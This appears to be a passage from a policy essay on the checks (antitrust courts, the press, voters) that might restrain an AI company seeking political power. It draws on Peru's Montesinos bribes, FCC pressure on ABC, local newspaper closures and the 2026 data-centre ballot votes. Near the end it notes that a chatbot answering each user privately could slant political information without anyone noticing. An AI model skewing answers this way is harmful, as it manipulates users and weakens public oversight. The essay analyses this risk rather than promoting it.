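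The penalty was milder than the government wanted. In September 2025, under Trump's second administration, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive deals for its search engine and for Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He reasoned in part that AI companies had already begun to compete with Google. The ban on exclusive deals for Gemini may matter most here, because it makes it harder for Google to turn its dominance of search into dominance of AI.

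The Federal Trade Commission did worse against Meta. It sued in December 2020 to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the commission had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, since TikTok and YouTube now competed with it. The ruling may well have been correct about 2025, but it also means that a company can keep what it bought if the market has changed by the time the case ends.

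The search case took nearly five years to reach a penalty in the trial court, and the Meta case took about as long to reach a ruling. In AI, OpenAI's share of business spending fell from half to about a quarter in two years, and Anthropic's revenue grew roughly ninefold in ten months. If automated research gave one company a decisive lead, its competitors might be gone before a court had finished defining the market.

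The president cannot fully control antitrust enforcement, which gives it an advantage over most federal regulation. States, competitors and customers can also sue under the federal antitrust laws, and dozens of states joined or filed cases against Google over search. A company that had won over the Justice Department would still have to defeat or settle with any of them that sued, though they would need to find evidence and experts without the department's help.

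## The press, public opinion and voters as checks

Rivals, prosecutors and voters can object to a company's political deals only if they hear about them, usually from the press. Peru's former intelligence chief left detailed records of what he paid to keep the press quiet. No American company could silence every news outlet, but local reporting is shrinking and broadcasters depend on federal licences. In November 2026 American voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they had the chance. But data centres are the most visible thing AI companies want from government, and voters are much less likely to notice a contract or a dropped investigation.

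### What Peru's intelligence chief paid

In the late 1990s, Vladimiro Montesinos bribed judges, politicians and media owners to keep President Alberto Fujimori in power. He filmed the meetings and demanded signed receipts, which he could use against anyone who turned on him. McMillan and Zoido (2004) used these records in *How to Subvert Democracy* to work out what he paid.

| Who took the bribes | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
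|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| The largest television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million, for all channels |

The total for judges is partly guesswork because many of their records are missing, but television clearly cost about ten times as much as a majority in Congress. McMillan and Zoido infer that Montesinos saw television as the greatest threat to the regime, since people generally pay more for what matters more to them.

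"How to Subvert Democracy: Montesinos in Peru" gives two reasons why bribing television channels was so expensive. The first is the owners' bargaining power. Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed only ten of the 69 opposition members for a majority, and if one asked for too much he could turn to another. He also needed only three of the five Supreme Court judges. But he needed every widely watched channel, because any one he hadn't bribed could expose him, so each owner could hold out for a high price.

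The second reason is that television helps people act together. A citizen who knows the government is corrupt gains little by protesting alone. When a national channel broadcasts the proof, people learn about the corruption and know that everyone else has too, so they can expect others to join them.

The regime ended in much this way. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos bribing another politician. Channel N, a cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed, showed it repeatedly. It had only tens of thousands of viewers, but the bigger channels soon showed the tape too. Fujimori then fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

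The bribe prices in Peru are weaker evidence about which check matters most in other countries. Judges there took smaller bribes partly because Fujimori had already weakened them. By 1997, 73% held provisional posts, so the government could dismiss them. The television owners were also much richer than the judges, so a few thousand dollars would hardly have tempted them. Bribing a judge might cost far more in the United States, where federal judges serve for life.

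### Why the United States is different

A company that wanted to hide a deal from Americans would have to silence far more outlets than Montesinos did, and many of them compete to publish what the others miss. It would also lack the state powers he had. When Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Peru's second-largest channel, broadcast investigations of the intelligence service, the government took away his citizenship, and with it his right to own a channel.

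Having many outlets can also keep a scandal from becoming shared knowledge, even when voters have plenty of information. Peruvians saw the same tape on a handful of channels, and that shared knowledge brought Fujimori down. Americans follow many different sources, so a scandal that fills one audience's news for a week may barely reach another.

A company could also influence the press without bribes. Anaconda legally bought newspapers and lent money to indebted editors. An AI company could buy an outlet, advertise heavily or pay publishers to use their articles. Elon Musk already controls SpaceXAI and the social network X. Payments for articles would work much like Anaconda's loans if a struggling publisher came to depend on them. McMillan and Zoido note that Peru's television channels were heavily in debt, while *El Comercio*, the newspaper whose owners also owned Channel N, was financially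 healthy. A change in coverage would be better evidence of influence than a payment, such as a publisher dropping critical stories about the company that its competitors continued to run.

### Federal pressure on broadcasters

The federal government can put pressure on broadcasters that no company could apply by itself. In April 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, began reviewing eight local stations owned by ABC, a Disney network, well before their licences were due to expire. Donald Trump was angry at the time about a joke by Jimmy Kimmel, one of ABC's hosts, and had repeatedly called for him to be fired, but the FCC said the review was about the company's diversity practices.

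ABC described the review as "a signal to every media company in the country" (Noveck, 2026, *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*). Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, replied that broadcasters use public airwaves worth billions of dollars for free and must serve the public interest in return. Broadcasters do have that duty, but the timing strongly suggests that the review was connected to what ABC had broadcast.

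In October, a few weeks before the midterms, ABC's lawyer told a federal judge that the FCC's review was already affecting the network's editorial decisions (PBS News, *ABC and Trump's FCC battle in federal court over free speech*, 2026). A court had halted the review by the end of November, but FCC Chairman Carr remained defiant (Butts, *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Loss*, 2026). The pressure may continue despite the ruling, because the FCC was due to hold another vote within weeks that relied on the same public interest standard (Coats, *Gomez*, 2026).

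The dispute had nothing to do with AI, but the same kind of threat could benefit an AI company with an ally in the White House. A network might drop an investigation of the president's favourite AI supplier without anyone asking it to, particularly if its owner also needed federal approval for a merger. A small station owner, unlike Disney, might not be able to afford to go to court. Newspapers and websites are safer from this particular threat because they don't need a licence.

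### When local newspapers close

National reporters cover the leading AI companies closely, but they are less likely to attend a state committee hearing on an AI bill or a county meeting about a data centre's permits. Local newspapers used to do much of this work, and they are disappearing. Nearly three closed each week over the past year, according to the Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). Another 26 counties lost their last local source of news, so 238 counties, about one in thirteen, now have none. Mergers are also shrinking local television newsrooms, notably in Indianapolis (Local News Initiative, *Consolidation City*, 2026).

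Companies seem to behave worse when they face less local scrutiny. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a local newspaper closed, nearby sites owned by listed companies committed 1.1% more violations of federal law and paid 15.2% more in penalties. The study compared the change at these sites with the change at sites elsewhere over the same period, using data on 26,450 violations at 10,647 sites, including factories, shops and mines, from 2000 to 2017.

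A town in economic decline might lose its newspaper and also see its companies cut corners, without one causing the other. Heese and colleagues tested for this. The effect appeared mainly in counties that had only one newspaper before the closure, and among large or well-known companies, which reporters cover most. It also appeared when they looked only at closures linked to the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers and had no obvious connection to companies' conduct.

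An increase of 1.1% is small, though the true increase may be larger because the data include only violations that regulators caught. The much bigger rise in penalties suggests that the violations became more serious. Since regulators still punished these companies, the study is evidence that companies break more rules without a local newspaper, not that they escape enforcement.

Local governments also seem to perform worse after a newspaper closes. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020), in *Financing dies in darkness?*, found that lenders charged them 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more on their bonds in the three years after a closure. An increase of 0.1 percentage points adds about $650,000 to the cost of an average $65 million bond issue. Borrowing costs rose in the county that lost its newspaper compared with a neighbouring county of similar size that kept one. The number of government employees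 grew too, by about four for every 1,000 residents.

Gao and colleagues found about the same effect in states with high and low internet use, so online news did not replace what the newspapers had done, at least in the years they studied. They also report that the number of journalists covering state legislatures fell by 35% between 2003 and 2014. States have passed most of the country's AI laws, and a company's lobbyists can weaken a bill more easily when no reporter is following it.

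A surviving local newspaper doesn't always act as a check on a powerful company. Gao and colleagues cite local media that played down toxic emissions from the chemical company DuPont, the largest employer in the area. Anaconda's newspapers also played down miners' deaths. A data centre employs few people once construction ends, so a local editor has less reason to protect it, although it may pay a large share of the county's taxes.

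Disclosure can still change decisions about AI companies without help from a local newspaper. Greg Brockman stopped funding Leading the Future after OpenAI employees criticized him, and they might never have known about his gifts if he had made them through a nonprofit that doesn't name its donors. In Memphis, the county issued a permit for some of xAI's gas turbines after environmental groups counted them. The county might have issued the permit anyway, but the count made the lack of permits much harder to ignore.

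### The votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of the 41 local measures that Ballotpedia counted. The results included five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three temporary halts (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters also overturned several decisions that favoured data centres, including four rezonings that the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, had approved to allow development.

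The pollster Alex Lundry counted 47 ballot measures and found that the side favouring restrictions won 46. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) also compares the results by type of ballot question.

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centres | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centres of any size | 4 | 78% |
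| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General planning rule that doesn't mention data centres | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required developers to give a financial guarantee before seeking a tax break, and 87% of voters approved it. The only measure to fail was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an outside review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. Without Harwood, average support for general planning rules rises to 57%, still well below the others. Five votes in different towns can't prove much, but they suggest that people feel more strongly about opposing a building they can picture than about adopting a procedure that might stop it.

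The towns that voted on data centres were not typical, since towns that welcomed them had little reason to hold a vote. Of the 38 measures that Ballotpedia had listed by September, 31 came from citizens' petitions (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). Opponents had to gather signatures for these petitions, so most of the votes took place where the opposition had already organised.

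Still, polls show that opposition is widespread. In CBS News's exit poll, 76% of voters opposed having a data centre in their own community, as did 62% of Republicans. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports large majorities opposed in every state with a close Senate race. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

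In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters were more opposed to data centres the closer they were to home. Voters split evenly on data centres nationally, 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

### Did data centres decide votes?

Estimates of how much the issue mattered depend heavily on the question. In NBC News's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a national survey by the pollster TrueDot.ai shortly before the election, only 3% named data centres as the most important issue.

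TrueDot also tested the effect of wording. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some." It asked the other half whether those positions influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported any influence. OpenAI paid for the survey and might have preferred a low number, but both halves answered in the same week, so the wording most likely explains the gap.

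Lundry concludes that the election was mainly about the cost of living, and that data centres were a part of it people could vote against. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their concern about data centres, and 15% named harm from AI. A Florida organiser told Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, that voters brought up utility bills and data centres at almost every door he knocked on. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans have become more worried about AI's effect on the environment over the past year.

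The US ballot votes on data centres are poor evidence of what people think about laws such as California's SB 53, because a voter who wants cheaper electricity may have no opinion on incident reports or outside audits. Earlier polls in Iowa and Ohio did find that voters put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

### Open favours and quiet ones

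Politicians who openly favour an unpopular industry risk losing office. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. Six weeks before the election in Texas, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data centre permits, which suggests that public opinion can restrain an official even before a vote. Abbott still lost, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard lines on data centres.

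Voters in Piqua could see what Meta wanted, knew which officials had agreed to it and could remove them. Most of the favours that would help a company rule informally are much harder to see. If the Pentagon extended an AI contract without competition, voters would see no immediate change in their electricity bills. If the Federal Trade Commission closed an investigation, most voters wouldn't know that there had been one. Even if voters found out, a favour would change their votes only if it mattered more to them than the economy, immigration and the other issues on which they judge a president.

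Opposition to data centres also affects the whole industry, and may even help the leading firm. A halt to new construction does the most harm to companies that still need to build, so a firm that already had enough computing power could keep its lead while its rivals looked for places to build. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity, according to Stanciuc, so the effect on competition could be large.

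Decisions that get little public attention need other people to challenge them, such as a losing bidder, an inspector general or a reporter with a source inside the agency. Voters can act on what these people discover only if it reaches them in a form they can understand. Peruvians had long suspected that their government was corrupt, but a video of a politician taking cash had more effect than years of suspicion. A broadcast about a biased contract specification would be much less memorable.

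### If most voters relied on one firm

Using a company's product doesn't make people support its politics. ChatGPT is very popular, but American voters opposed data centres by large margins. California farmers and merchants depended on the Southern Pacific railroad for decades, and many resented it more because they had no alternative.

Dependence is more dangerous when people could suffer personally for opposing the company, as the Anaconda employees who withdrew their names from a petition in 1930 could have. An AI company could have a milder form of this power over people who kept their work, medical records and finances in its system. It could influence them without threats by warning, perhaps correctly, that a proposed law would raise prices or remove a feature they used every day. They could ignore the warning and switch if a rival offered the same service, but without an adequate rival,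 many would probably ask their representatives to vote against the law.

The company would also supply some of what people read about the dispute. Critics can point to bias in a newspaper article because its readers all see the same text, but a chatbot answers each person privately, and no user knows what the others were told. Its users therefore lack the shared knowledge that made television so valuable in Peru. Researchers can look for bias by asking a chatbot the same question thousands of times, but this gets harder as its answers depend more on the data it has about each user.

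Public opposition would probably last longest where the company visibly raised people's expenses, such as their electricity bills. It would be weaker if the company sought looser safety rules, because people don't notice the accidents that safety rules prevent, but a delayed or restricted product would annoy them immediately.
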